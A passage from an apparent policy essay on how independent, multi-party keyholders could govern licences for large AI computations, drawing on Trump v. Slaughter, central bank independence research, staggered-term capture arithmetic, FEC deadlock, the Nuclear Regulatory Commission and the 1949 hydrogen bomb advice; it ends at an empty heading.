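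*Private keyholders.* Roberts cited several private bodies chartered by Congress, including Georgetown University and a society of florists, as examples of organisations that need not have any executive power. Chip makers and AI companies could likewise agree by contract to run large computations only with the approval of independent trustees. The president could not fire the trustees, because they would have no government power. But the companies could change the contract or choose friendly trustees, and new companies would not have to join. If Congress made the trustees' approval compulsory, it would give them power over other people's property, which would raise the constitutional problem that using private trustees was meant to avoid.

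The main attraction of foreign keyholders is that no president can dismiss them, and *Slaughter* does not change that. The legal difficulty depends on where the foreign veto comes from. A foreign government that holds part of a key to a project it joined acts on its own authority. But if an American statute required a foreign government's approval before an American company could use its own chips, the company could object that someone who answers to no American official was applying American law. A president might also order the company to ignore the foreign refusal, and then only the hardware could stop it from using the chips.

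### A board that the president can dismiss

A commission without for-cause protection has the fewest legal difficulties. It would be a weaker check but of some use, because the president still needs the Senate to confirm the heads of agencies.

How much this helps depends on the threshold. Suppose a run needs approval from five of nine keyholders, and seven of them refuse one that the president wants. He can dismiss all seven that day. If the law lets a majority of the remaining members act, the other two can approve the run at once. If the chips require five signatures, he needs three new keyholders, and the Senate can question them in public or reject them. The delay would disappear if the law let him fill the seats temporarily without the Senate.

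The cryptography could delay the president for longer than the law does. A dismissed official's private key still works until the chips stop accepting it, and in some designs only the existing keyholders can change the list of accepted keys. Two remaining members could not add the replacements' keys alone. A court would probably order the dismissed keyholders to hand over their keys or sign the change, but they would at least have to obey or defy the order in public.

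A fixed threshold makes it easier for a president to stop computing altogether. If he dismissed any five of the nine, the remaining four could not renew any licences. With licences that last only days, every chip that needed one would soon shut down. He could use that threat to extract concessions from AI companies or to hurry the Senate into confirming his nominees. Allowing a minimum amount of computing without signatures would weaken the threat.

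## Central banks: the case for and against insulated experts

The Supreme Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection mainly because of the history of American banking, which no new body could share. Economists defend independent central banks for a different reason, which may also apply to compute keys. They argue that a government can get better results by giving some decisions to people it cannot control, because the public will then believe its promises. Many governments have accepted this argument for interest rates, so there are decades of data on the effects.

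### A promise the government would break

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can leave its citizens worse off by choosing the best available policy at every moment. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect them. But once the houses are there, protecting them makes sense. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

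Inflation works in a similar way. A government can reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise, but only if they rise faster than people expected when they agreed their wages and prices. In Kydland and Prescott's model,

u = u₀ + a(e − p)

where u is unemployment, u₀ its normal rate, p inflation, e the inflation people expected, and a the strength of the effect of a surprise. Suppose that normal unemployment is 5%, a is one half, and the cost to society is p² + 8u.

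| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Unemployment | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 40 |
| 0% | 2% | 4% | 36 |
| 2% | 0% | 6% | 48 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 44 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government does better by breaking it. People know this, so they expect 2% inflation. Keeping the promise would then raise unemployment to 6%, so the government lets inflation reach 2%. The resulting loss is 44, compared with 40 if people had believed the promise and the government had kept it, and employment is no higher.

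Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow fixed rules, but did not propose independent central bankers. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) recount in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* that in 1983 Robert Barro and David Gordon tied the temptation to elections, and that in 1985 Kenneth Rogoff suggested a government could remedy it by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example, a banker who gave each point of unemployment a weight of 2 instead of 8 would choose inflation of 0.5%, and the loss to society would fall to 40.25. But this works only if the government cannot replace the banker when the temptation returns.

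A government that controlled compute keys would face the same problem. It might announce that it will refuse licences for dangerous training runs, but a company that doubts this will build its data centre anyway. Refusing a licence at that point would waste billions of dollars and might let a rival country get ahead, so the government would be tempted to approve the run, as the company expected. The threat of refusal is more believable if it comes from keyholders whom the government cannot replace.

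Companies need protection from broken promises too. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, the public benefits if anyone may copy it, but a government that always allowed copying would get fewer inventions. Similarly, a government could promise licences to every developer that meets a safety standard, then, once the data centres are running, withhold them to extract concessions.

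### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries. Those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and independence made little difference to growth or unemployment. The model predicts this, because the public cannot be surprised by inflation forever.

A comparison of 16 countries cannot show that independence caused low inflation. A public that hates inflation may both demand an independent central bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* raises this objection, and adds that researchers had to turn legal texts into scores and that they combined periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. The scoring is still a problem, as Eijffinger and de Haan's *Central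 Bank Independence and Accountability* found that indexes built on the same original method give strikingly different results for some central banks.

Newer studies follow countries over time. In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque examined legal reforms in 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. Greater independence slowed excessive growth of the money supply, but larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), an average reform raised a central bank's credibility by 6% after ten years. Credibility was measured by how close inflation came to the bank's official target. The effects were stronger in democracies.

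That benefit is real, but modest and slow. The link between independence and inflation also seems to have weakened since the 1990s, when many countries adopted inflation targets and inflation fell widely. Capital Economics' *How crucial is central bank independence?* (2025) concluded that economists have often overstated the evidence, though the consultancy still expected sustained political interference to be costly.

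A central bank's legal status may also differ from how politicians treat it. Bolhuis and colleagues studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 countries between 2000 and 2024. They classified 50 of these (38%) as politically motivated, for example because a president had forced the old governor out or installed an ally. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. A country's share of politically motivated changes was almost unrelated to how independent its central bank was in law.

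After a politically motivated change of central bank governor, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose. Forecasters expected an ordinary governor to raise rates by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra point of expected inflation, but they expected a political appointee to raise them by only about 0.5. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the new governor had unorthodox views, and then by about one point.

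These results are better evidence of cause than the early comparisons, because Bolhuis and colleagues allowed for earlier trends in inflation, growth and interest rates. But governments may interfere because they see trouble coming, and the estimates for inflation are imprecise. The researchers also identified unorthodox governors using news coverage from their whole time in office, so some may have earned the label by letting inflation rise.

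### Pressure on officials who keep their jobs

Politicians can influence a central banker without dismissing anyone. In 1971 Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chair of the Federal Reserve, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Burns had legal protection, but he was a Republican and a friend of Nixon's, and he reportedly gave in.

Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Nixon had 160, and Bill Clinton, who served longer, had six. A president may call the chair for advice in a recession, so Drechsel used the events of late 1971 to separate pressure from ordinary contact. He estimated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7% over the following decade without increasing output.

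The method assumes that pressure lowers interest rates and raises prices, so it can estimate how large and lasting the rise in prices is, but not test whether pressure causes inflation. It leaves the effect on output open, and the evidence on that effect conflicts. Bolhuis and colleagues found that growth sped up for a time after central bank governors were replaced for political reasons. If they are right, a president who wants a boom before an election has a reason to interfere, even if the country is worse off later.

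Political pressure on central banks is fairly common. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) cite Carola Binder's study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, which found that about 10% faced political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal independence. They also describe a "seesaw effect", in which a government grants a central bank independence and then regains control by appointing allies. *Central bank independence*, from The Unassuming Economist, quotes Rogoff, who had proposed appointing conservative central bankers, as writing in 2019 that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking".

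Keyholders would probably be easier to pressure in secret than central bankers. Investors watch every change in interest rates and ask why it happened, but few outsiders could tell whether a classified training run deserved its licence.

### Tucker's conditions for insulation

Paul Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out in *Unelected Power* when a democracy may give power to officials it cannot easily remove. He rejects the common argument that technical decisions belong to experts, because experts can advise in public while an elected politician decides. He argues that insulation is justified instead when politicians cannot keep a promise the public wants them to keep.

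Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his full list. A legislature should insulate an agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

1. It can specify the goal.
2. The public's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. Politicians could not credibly commit to the policy themselves.
4. The agency's tools are likely to work, and experts outside the agency can judge its performance.
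5. The agency will not make big choices about values or about who gains and loses, or shift political power.
6. The legislature can oversee both the agency and the system it runs.
7. Society can reward the officials with enough esteem to keep them loyal to the goal.

Tucker also has rules for designing the agency. Its members should have equal votes and long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to appoint a committee of allies. Any power politicians have to overrule the agency should be written into law and used openly. In an emergency, only elected politicians may extend the agency's powers. Some of the chip designs would break that last rule, because their keyholders could sign an update that changed their own membership or voting threshold.

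Critics think the case for insulation no longer holds even for central banks. Lawrence Summers, who had co-written the 1993 comparison, told Tucker in 2017 that the main problem was now too little inflation, so the original argument had lost its force. Central banks were also making choices about credit and government debt that usually belong to elected politicians. The return of inflation in 2021 weakened the first objection but not the second. Otmar Issing, a former chief economist of the European Central Bank, similarly argues on the SAFE Finance Blog that independence is justified in a democracy only if the mandate is clear and narrow.

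In reply, Tucker argues partly from the separation of powers. A president who controlled the money supply could pay for his plans through inflation without asking the legislature for taxes. An independent central bank takes that option away. A similar argument could apply to compute keys. If AI systems can replace soldiers and civil servants, a president who controlled all the licences could obtain a workforce the legislature never agreed to pay for.

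A different objection is that independent officials face too few consequences when they fail. Eijffinger and de Haan think somebody should be able to penalise a central bank that misses its objectives, though people often treat publishing information as enough to make it accountable. That power is hard to combine with insulation, because it gives any politician who holds it a reason to look for failures.

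### Do compute keys meet the conditions?

Compute keys clearly meet the commitment condition, because a government would be tempted to approve a risky run it had promised to refuse. They fit most of the other conditions much less well.

*An agreed goal.* Nearly everyone wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, but legislators could not check whether keyholders were reducing the risk. For banks, Tucker suggests stating how often the public would tolerate a crisis like that of 2008. A legislature could set a similar number for AI, but it would have no past catastrophes to compare it with. A narrower goal would be easier to check. For example, a law could limit the share of licensed compute that any one company or official may control, and auditors could calculate each share from the licences.

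*Stable preferences.* American policy on AI has changed quickly. Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, and within a year and a half of taking office his own administration was restricting models. A body whose members serve fourteen-year terms could end up defending a policy that the public had supported only briefly.

*Reliable tools and outside experts.* Ansari gave shared control of training runs the lowest grade for technical readiness, so nobody can yet be confident that the keys would work. There are plenty of AI experts, but many work for, or hope to work for, the companies that would apply for licences.

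*No big choices about values or power.* When a central bank raises interest rates, it helps savers and hurts borrowers, but it normally sets one rate for the whole economy. Keyholders would decide on individual applicants, and a refusal could ruin one company and enrich its competitor. A general power to decide which AI gets built would also shift political power, which Tucker's conditions rule out.

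In this respect, keyholders would resemble bank supervisors more than a committee that sets interest rates. Supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition. Tucker objects that legislators therefore cannot judge supervisors until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values. Commercial and military secrets would put keyholders in the same position. A legislative committee with access to the secrets could help, but only if its members understood the tests well enough to question them.

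A central banker can win esteem for low inflation, which everyone can see. Keyholders would have no such visible success, so they might seek esteem by refusing too often.

Tucker's list leaves out whether a decision can be reversed, although he counts learning by trial and error among the values of democracy. The Federal Reserve usually sets interest rates eight times a year and can reverse a mistaken decision at the next meeting, even if the effects last longer. Keyholders can likewise reverse a refusal, but they can't always reverse an approval. This is a reason to insulate the power to refuse more strongly than the power to approve.

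The conditions therefore support insulated keyholders for a narrow task, such as refusing runs that break a limit set by the legislature, but not for judging which AI is worth having. Some countries divide monetary policy this way. The British government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate, according to EconoFact. In 2018, New Zealand changed its law to give its central bank an employment goal as well. Voters could likewise influence how much risk keyholders should accept, without deciding who gets a particular licence.

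### How long it takes to capture a board

Staggered terms limit how quickly a president can appoint a majority. If a board has n seats, each with a term of T years, and the terms end at regular intervals, one seat opens every T/n years. Filling k seats then takes about kT/n years, or up to T/n years less if a term ends just after the president takes office.

The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with fourteen-year terms, so a seat opens every two years and replacing a majority of four takes about eight years. A president who relied on expiring terms alone would fill the fourth seat about seven years after taking office, near the end of a second term, because the governors' terms end in January of even-numbered years and presidents take office in January of odd-numbered years. The Federal Trade Commission's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, so replacing a majority of three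 would take just over four years even if nobody could be dismissed.

For compute keys, the threshold matters as well. Approval under a k-of-n rule needs k seats, while blocking needs n − k + 1. With seven keyholders and fourteen-year terms, the times are:

| Threshold | Years to capture approval | Years to capture a blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 of 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 of 7 | 12 | 4 |
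| 7 of 7 | 14 | 2 |

The time a president needs to appoint enough members to force a run through and the time needed to appoint enough to block one always add up to 16 years, or (n + 1)T/n for n seats with T-year terms. Raising the approval threshold lengthens the first but shortens the second. Only longer terms slow both kinds of capture. Adding seats hardly helps, since filling a bare majority takes slightly more than half a term on a board of any size.

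These figures assume that everyone serves a full term, but central bankers often leave early. If governors stayed for seven years on average, one would leave each year, and four seats would open in four years instead of eight. If departures came at random, some of those leaving would be the president's own appointees, so capture would take a little over five years. In the study by Bolhuis and colleagues, governors who left for political reasons had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 for the others.

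When an opponent is dismissed or resigns early, the president doesn't have to wait for that seat's term to end. If a president could dismiss two of the seven governors, filling four seats would take about four years. If a president could dismiss all of them at will, as *Slaughter* would probably allow for a new federal board, staggered terms would protect the board only for as long as it took to confirm replacements.

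The Federal Reserve in 2026 shows how much can depend on one person. Adriana Kugler, a Biden appointee, resigned in August 2025, several months before her term ended, and Trump gave her seat to Stephen Miran. Miran voted for lower interest rates than his colleagues wanted at every meeting he attended, according to investingLive's *Fed's Miran submits resignation from Fed board with Warsh replacing him* (2026). When Kevin Warsh became chair in May, he took Miran's seat, so Trump's appointees still held three of the board's seven seats. In PBS's *Powell says he will stay on Fed board after chair term ends*, the journalist David Wessel pointed out that if Lisa Cook, Jerome Powell or Michael Barr left, Trump's appointees would gain a majority.

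Powell decided to stay on as an ordinary governor after his term as chair, which he may do until January 2028. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Nominee Warsh Advances But Powell Says He'll Stay On* reports that no chair had done this for 78 years.

A majority of the board would not be enough to control interest rates. The committee that sets them has twelve voters, and five are heads of regional banks whom the president does not appoint, as CBS News explains. A decision needs seven votes, so a president relying only on governors would have to fill all seven board seats, which takes fourteen years. But the board approves the choice of regional heads, so a board majority loyal to the president could gradually influence the other five votes.

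If the Fed's seven governors held compute keys under a 5-of-7 rule, Trump's three appointees could already block any licence, and he would need two more to approve one. But appointees don't always obey the president who chose them. Trump first made Powell chair, and Powell went on to resist his demands for lower rates. Counting appointments therefore shows only how soon a president could capture a board if his appointees cooperated.

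The Senate can delay capture further by refusing to confirm nominees. After Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, Irwin's *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* (2026) predicted that the new Senate would block candidates it considered too close to the administration. Federal Reserve governors can stay after their terms end until a successor is ready, so a standoff need not leave a seat empty. Keyholders would need a similar rule, because under a 5-of-7 threshold, one empty seat cuts the number of keyholders needed to block a licence from three to two, and three empty seats stop all licences.

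Staggered terms slow down every new majority, including one that voters elected because the old keyholders were corrupt or incompetent. Dismissal for cause could remove the corrupt ones, but voters who simply disagreed with the board might have to win two presidential elections before they could change it. Tucker's open override would let elected politicians act sooner. But on chips, the override would need its own key, and a president who wanted to capture the system would need only that key. A safer version would let the legislature change the limits that keyholders apply, after a public vote, without letting it sign licences.

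## The US Federal Election Commission: party balance and deadlock

Staggered terms only delay a party that wants to take over a board. On a board with an even number of seats, a party-balance rule, which limits how many members may belong to one party, can keep either party from ever holding a majority. But the board may then be unable to decide anything. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the laws on money in American federal elections, has worked this way for about fifty years.

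### Six members and four votes

Congress created the commission in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, and meant to appoint most of the commissioners itself. The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that it could not, so the president nominates all six and the Senate confirms them. At most three may belong to the same party. The commission needs four votes to pursue a complaint, issue a rule or give an advisory opinion, which tells a campaign whether a planned action is legal. With every seat full, this is a 4 of 6 threshold, so three commissioners from either party can block a decision but can't make one alone.

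For years, presidents filled the other party's seats from lists provided by its leaders in Congress. The law doesn't give each party the right to choose its own three commissioners, and Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter* describes the practice as a norm that had been weakening for some time. Congress also gave the commissioners no protection against being removed without cause.

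If the commissioners split evenly on a complaint, the FEC does nothing about it. The default outcome therefore favours whoever stands accused.

### How often the commissioners split

The Congressional Research Service examined the votes of a newly appointed commission in its first year, 2008–09. It found that a minority of cases deadlocked, and that the commissioners voted in party blocs in every deadlock. The FEC later gave a House committee its own figures for the enforcement cases it closed between April 2019 and April 2023.

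| Period | Type of decision | What the count includes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | Enforcement cases | Cases in which a deadlock occurred | About 13% |
| 2008–09 | Advisory opinions | Opinions on which a deadlock occurred | About 17% |
| 2008–09 | New rules | Rules on which a deadlock occurred | None |
| 2019–23 | Enforcement cases | Cases with at least one split vote | 64% (289 of 451) |
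| 2019–23 | Enforcement cases | The same, plus cases where a vote fell short of four for other reasons | 69% (313 of 451) |

The FEC objected that its figures overstate deadlock, because a case counts even if only one of several motions failed. For example, commissioners might split over a large fine and then agree on a smaller one. In an earlier reply to the same committee, the FEC had separated cases with some split votes from cases with only split votes. The definition can change the result substantially. In the early months of 2023, half of the closed cases had a split vote, but 91% had at least one motion that got fewer than four votes.

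Some of the rise from 13% to 64% may therefore come from how each body counted. But other observers also thought the commission had changed. In *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Holman and Winchester describe a sharp party split that had spread within a few years to audits, rules and advisory opinions as well as enforcement.

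In a percentage, a late filing also counts as much as a secret million-dollar donation. According to Executive Functions, commissioners have usually tied in the big cases that one party or the other cared about most, which are the cases where an independent enforcer would be most useful.

### Failure or feature

At a House hearing in 2023, Democrats called for changes to the commission's membership and Republicans defended the gridlock, according to Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023).

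The defence of party balance is that a party in control of the FEC could investigate its opponents' donors before an election and ignore its own. Sean Cooksey, then the commission's Republican vice chairman, called the FEC the only agency whose sole purpose is to regulate political speech, which the Constitution protects (*Written Testimony of Sean J. Cooksey*, 2023). If a wrongful penalty does more harm than an unpunished violation, it makes sense to require votes from both parties. Executive Functions adds that neither party would have agreed to create the commission if the other could control it.

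Critics reply that the even split protects the parties from each other but does little to protect the public from them. A tie also favors commissioners who read the law narrowly, since they get their way whenever a disagreement about what it forbids ends in a three-to-three vote.

Members of Congress have proposed more than once to change the number of commissioners, including in a 2015–16 House bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Election Commission*. A commission of five would rarely tie, but the president's party would usually hold three of the seats, giving it the one-party control that defenders of deadlock fear.

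### Nineteen months without a quorum

Three commissioners left in early 2025. Cooksey, a Republican, resigned, and Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. The Hill's *FEC to lose quorum after another commissioner resigns* reported that Allen Dickerson, also a Republican, resigned on 30 April, the day his term was due to end. That left the commission with three members when it needed four votes.

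Vacancies had made blocking easier even before that, since two members out of five could stop a decision, and one out of four.

Trump was the first president to fire a commissioner from the other party. Weintraub said the firing was illegal but did not go to court. She was also a poor example of an accountable official, having held her seat for 23 years, 18 of them after her term had ended, because commissioners may stay until they are replaced. This rule prevents vacancies, but it also lets presidents and senators avoid deciding whether an official deserves another term.

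A third Republican left in October 2025, leaving only two Democrats on the commission. In February 2026 Trump nominated two Republicans. Democratic senators complained in the Office of Senator Padilla's *Letter to President Trump re FEC Nominations* (2026) that he had not acted on the Democratic candidate their leader had put forward months earlier at the White House's request.

The Senate had still not acted on the nominations when Democrats won control of it in November. Former Republican commissioners urged the outgoing majority to act, warning that Democrats could otherwise block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*). On 1 December, a Senate committee approved both nominees on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate expected to vote on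 7 December and was likely to confirm them. The FEC would then have two members from each party, and any one of the four could block a decision.

Without a quorum, the commission cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, according to Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service. Its staff still publish campaign finance reports. When Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic fundraising group, sued over a delay in handling a complaint, the commission filed a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (FEC, 2026). CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) that the commission could not enforce the law in what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record. Broussard (2026), the commission's chair, asked for a working commission in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, writing that she wanted six commissioners but would accept four.

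By December, more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting, and about a third of them were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. Once that limit passes, even a commission with a new quorum cannot seek the penalty, so the accused avoid it permanently. While the vacancies kept the commission from enforcing the law, the Justice Department, which the president controls, could still prosecute campaign finance crimes without the votes from both parties that the commission needs.

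### Do presidents appoint real opponents?

A party-balance rule would be pointless if a Democratic president could fill the Republican seats with people who agreed with Democrats. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested whether this happens, using data on 578 people whom six presidents appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They estimated each person's politics from campaign donations, on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative).

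Under Jimmy Carter, the average political gap between appointees from his own party and those from the other was 0.80. It was about the same under Ronald Reagan, but doubled to 1.62 under Bill Clinton and reached 1.92 under Barack Obama. Since 2000, appointees from the same party have had almost the same politics whether a Democratic or a Republican president appointed them.

The most likely explanation is that the parties changed. Carter could find liberal Republicans to appoint, but Obama could find very few who were qualified. Feinstein and Hemel did not find that the gap was widest when the president's opponents controlled the Senate, as it should have been if Senate pressure were responsible. The party-balance rule also had its own effect, because appointees to posts without it did not divide into two camps in the same way.

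Donations are an imperfect measure, since someone hoping for a seat might give money to look loyal. Feinstein and Hemel checked for this among members of the Federal Communications Commission and found no sign that they revealed different politics once they had the job. A more serious limit is that the study covers who got the seats but not what they did in them. Its data also end before Trump, and it cannot count the opponents whom a president never nominated.

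On boards with an odd number of seats, a party-balance rule can have the side effect of helping a new president gain a majority sooner. Suppose a board has five members and one seat opens each year. Without the rule, a new president might face five opponents and need three years to replace a majority. With it, the president faces at most three opponents and needs to replace only one. Feinstein and Hemel conclude that such rules on average speed up a new president's takeover. An evenly split board of six avoids this weakness because neither party may hold more than three seats, however many open up.

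### What Slaughter leaves of party balance

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Court left party-balance rules in place but refused to treat them as a reason to protect an agency from the president's removal power. A president may therefore fire every member from the other party, and the law does not require him to replace them.

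Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter*, by Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes two ways around party-balance rules. The easier one is to leave the other party's seats empty. The five-seat Commodity Futures Trading Commission has run with a single commissioner for more than a year. The president could also nominate a lifelong supporter who has just registered as an independent, because party membership counts only at the time of nomination.

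Something similar has already happened at the Commission on Civil Rights, an advisory body on which no party may hold more than four of the eight seats. Feinstein and Hemel recount that two Republican members re-registered as independents in 2003 and 2004. President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans, and the Justice Department approved. But such tricks used to be rare. Of 216 appointments to seats that the president's party could not fill, only seven went to independents, and several of those seven did lean towards the other party.

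The party-balance rules may not survive a legal challenge. Reiter, in *The Likely Weakened Role of “Independent Agencies” in a Post-Humphrey’s Executor World*, asks why a president who may fire all the Democrats on a board should have to nominate them. A reasonable answer is that the Constitution gives the Senate a share in appointments and Congress has long set qualifications for the offices it creates. Courts have not settled the question. In two FEC cases, in 1993 and 1999, they declined to rule because nobody could show that the president would have chosen different people without the rule.

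A fixed quorum now protects a board better than the party-balance rule does. Where a majority of the members in office is enough for a quorum, a president can fire all his opponents and run the agency through one ally. At the FEC, firing the three members from the other party would leave three, too few to act. He could paralyse the commission but not use it, unless the Senate confirmed a fourth member who would side with him. Kelliher in Notice & Comment thinks a president might ask courts to strike down fixed quorums too. But he points out that a Senate controlled by the other party could refuse to confirm the president's nominees unless the president paired them with nominees from that party.

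A cryptographic threshold is also a fixed quorum, but one that a court could not remove just by striking it from the statute.

### Two parties and everyone else

Party balance provides less input legitimacy than it seems to, because millions of Americans support neither party and presidents have almost never appointed any of them to the commission. The Reform Party, a small third party, brought the 1999 case against the FEC's rule and lost. Supporters can answer that the two main parties have the votes, staff and motive to watch each other, which six unaffiliated citizens might lack.

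That motive is useful only where the parties disagree. Both benefit from weak enforcement of campaign finance law, and both could come to depend on money from AI companies. Three Republicans and three Democrats who had all worked for those companies would satisfy a party-balance rule. They would also represent nobody outside the United States. To be protected from industry, a compute board would need separate conflict-of-interest rules and a seat for someone whom neither party had chosen.

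### An odd number for nuclear reactors

Congress chose a different structure from the FEC's for regulating nuclear power, a dangerous technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has five members, at most three of them from one party, so it cannot tie when every seat is full and everyone votes. The president's party normally has the majority, so an election can change nuclear policy within a few years. The minority can object to decisions but cannot block them.

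Its members also had for-cause protection, but Trump fired one without giving a cause in June 2025. The commission writes and enforces binding rules, so on Kelliher's reading in Notice & Comment, the president can now presumably fire its members at will. An odd-numbered board relies heavily on for-cause protection, because a president can control its decisions by replacing one or two opponents.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is also a useful model because the effect of a delayed decision depends on what is being decided. A company may not run a new reactor until it has a licence. But if the owner of an existing reactor applies for renewal in good time, the old licence stays in force until the commission decides. One reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, ran this way for about five years after its original licence period ended in 2013. In an emergency, the commission's staff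 can order a shutdown without waiting for the commissioners to vote. In 1987, they ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

### A tie among six keyholders

Suppose six people hold compute keys, three from each party. Every decision needs four signatures, and licences last 30 days. A 3–3 split would affect three kinds of decision very differently.

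| Decision | Result of a tie | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| New licence | The computation never starts | People who fear it, and the applicant's competitors |
| Renewal | The chips stop when the licence expires | Anyone who wants the operator to make concessions |
| Emergency shutdown | The chips run until the licence expires | The operator |

If one party wants a new licence for a computation that would help it hold on to power, the other party's three keyholders can refuse, which is the purpose of the rule. But refusals can also do harm. The usual defence of the FEC is that a tie prevents either party from using the agency against its opponents, because the agency harms people by acting. That defence does not carry over to keyholders, since three of them could turn down every company that had given money to the other party, without anyone else's agreement.

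Refusing a renewal gives the three even more power. Hospitals or banks might already depend on the system, so the operator would be under pressure to concede something before the 30 days ran out. The keyholders could prevent this by letting three signatures renew a licence on unchanged terms. A tie would then keep the chips running, and stopping them would take four refusals. But one party could then keep a friendly company's chips running after the other had found good reason to stop them.

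In an emergency, a tie could instead keep the chips running. Suppose that on the fifth day of a 30-day licence, three keyholders see evidence that the operator is using its chips to break into power stations. They need a fourth signature to revoke the licence, and without one the chips can run for another 25 days. Three-day licences would cut the wait to three days at most. But the keyholders would have to sign about 122 renewals a year for each operator instead of 12, and any three of them could use each renewal to make demands.

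Vacancies would also do far more damage at a body holding compute keys than at the FEC, where campaigns carried on with less supervision. A government would not accept nineteen months without any licensed computing, and would probably fill the seats in a hurry or abandon the keys.

A better arrangement would follow the nuclear commission and set a separate rule for each decision. Starting a computation could require four signatures, and renewing a licence on the same terms could require three. Any three keyholders could suspend a licence for a week, even if the other three wanted to renew it. The suspension would then lapse unless a fourth keyholder or a judge confirmed it. The law would have to forbid a second suspension on the same evidence, or three keyholders could keep a company shut down indefinitely. A suspension order would take effect only when the current licence ran out if the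 chips could not receive it, so licences for the most dangerous systems would still have to be short.

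## Secret or recorded votes: the 1949 hydrogen bomb advice and central bank committees

If three keyholders from one party refused every company that had given money to the other party, voters could punish them only if they knew who had refused. But when votes are recorded, meaning published with the name of whoever cast them, a president can also see whom to dismiss and a briber can see whom to pay. In 1949, eight scientists and engineers who advised the US government on the hydrogen bomb signed their views in a secret report. Five years later, the government used the report against one of them.

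### The advice of October 1949

In September 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some officials and physicists wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super". The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October.

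Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer (1949), in *General Advisory Committee’s Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*, told the commission that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But nobody at the meeting would endorse such an effort. The fuel was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted, so the advisers expected the weapon to kill civilians across hundreds of square miles. They objected to this weapon rather than to nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for more bomb material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield.

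The eight advisers disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment and wrote, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing", but wanted the president to invite other countries to make the same pledge. Each group signed its own annex. All eight also asked the commission to declassify enough information for a public statement, so they did not choose the secrecy.

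The five commissioners were divided too. Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, sent Truman a memorandum in which he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against building the super (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control, then build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Smyth added that a decision not to go ahead is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead, an argument that also applies to compute licences. All five thought public discussion was necessary, and warned that leaks and conjecture would dominate it if the president did not state the facts.

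Truman rejected the majority's advice. In January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, as the Nuclear Museum recounts. The public could not read the arguments against his decision.

### How the report came back

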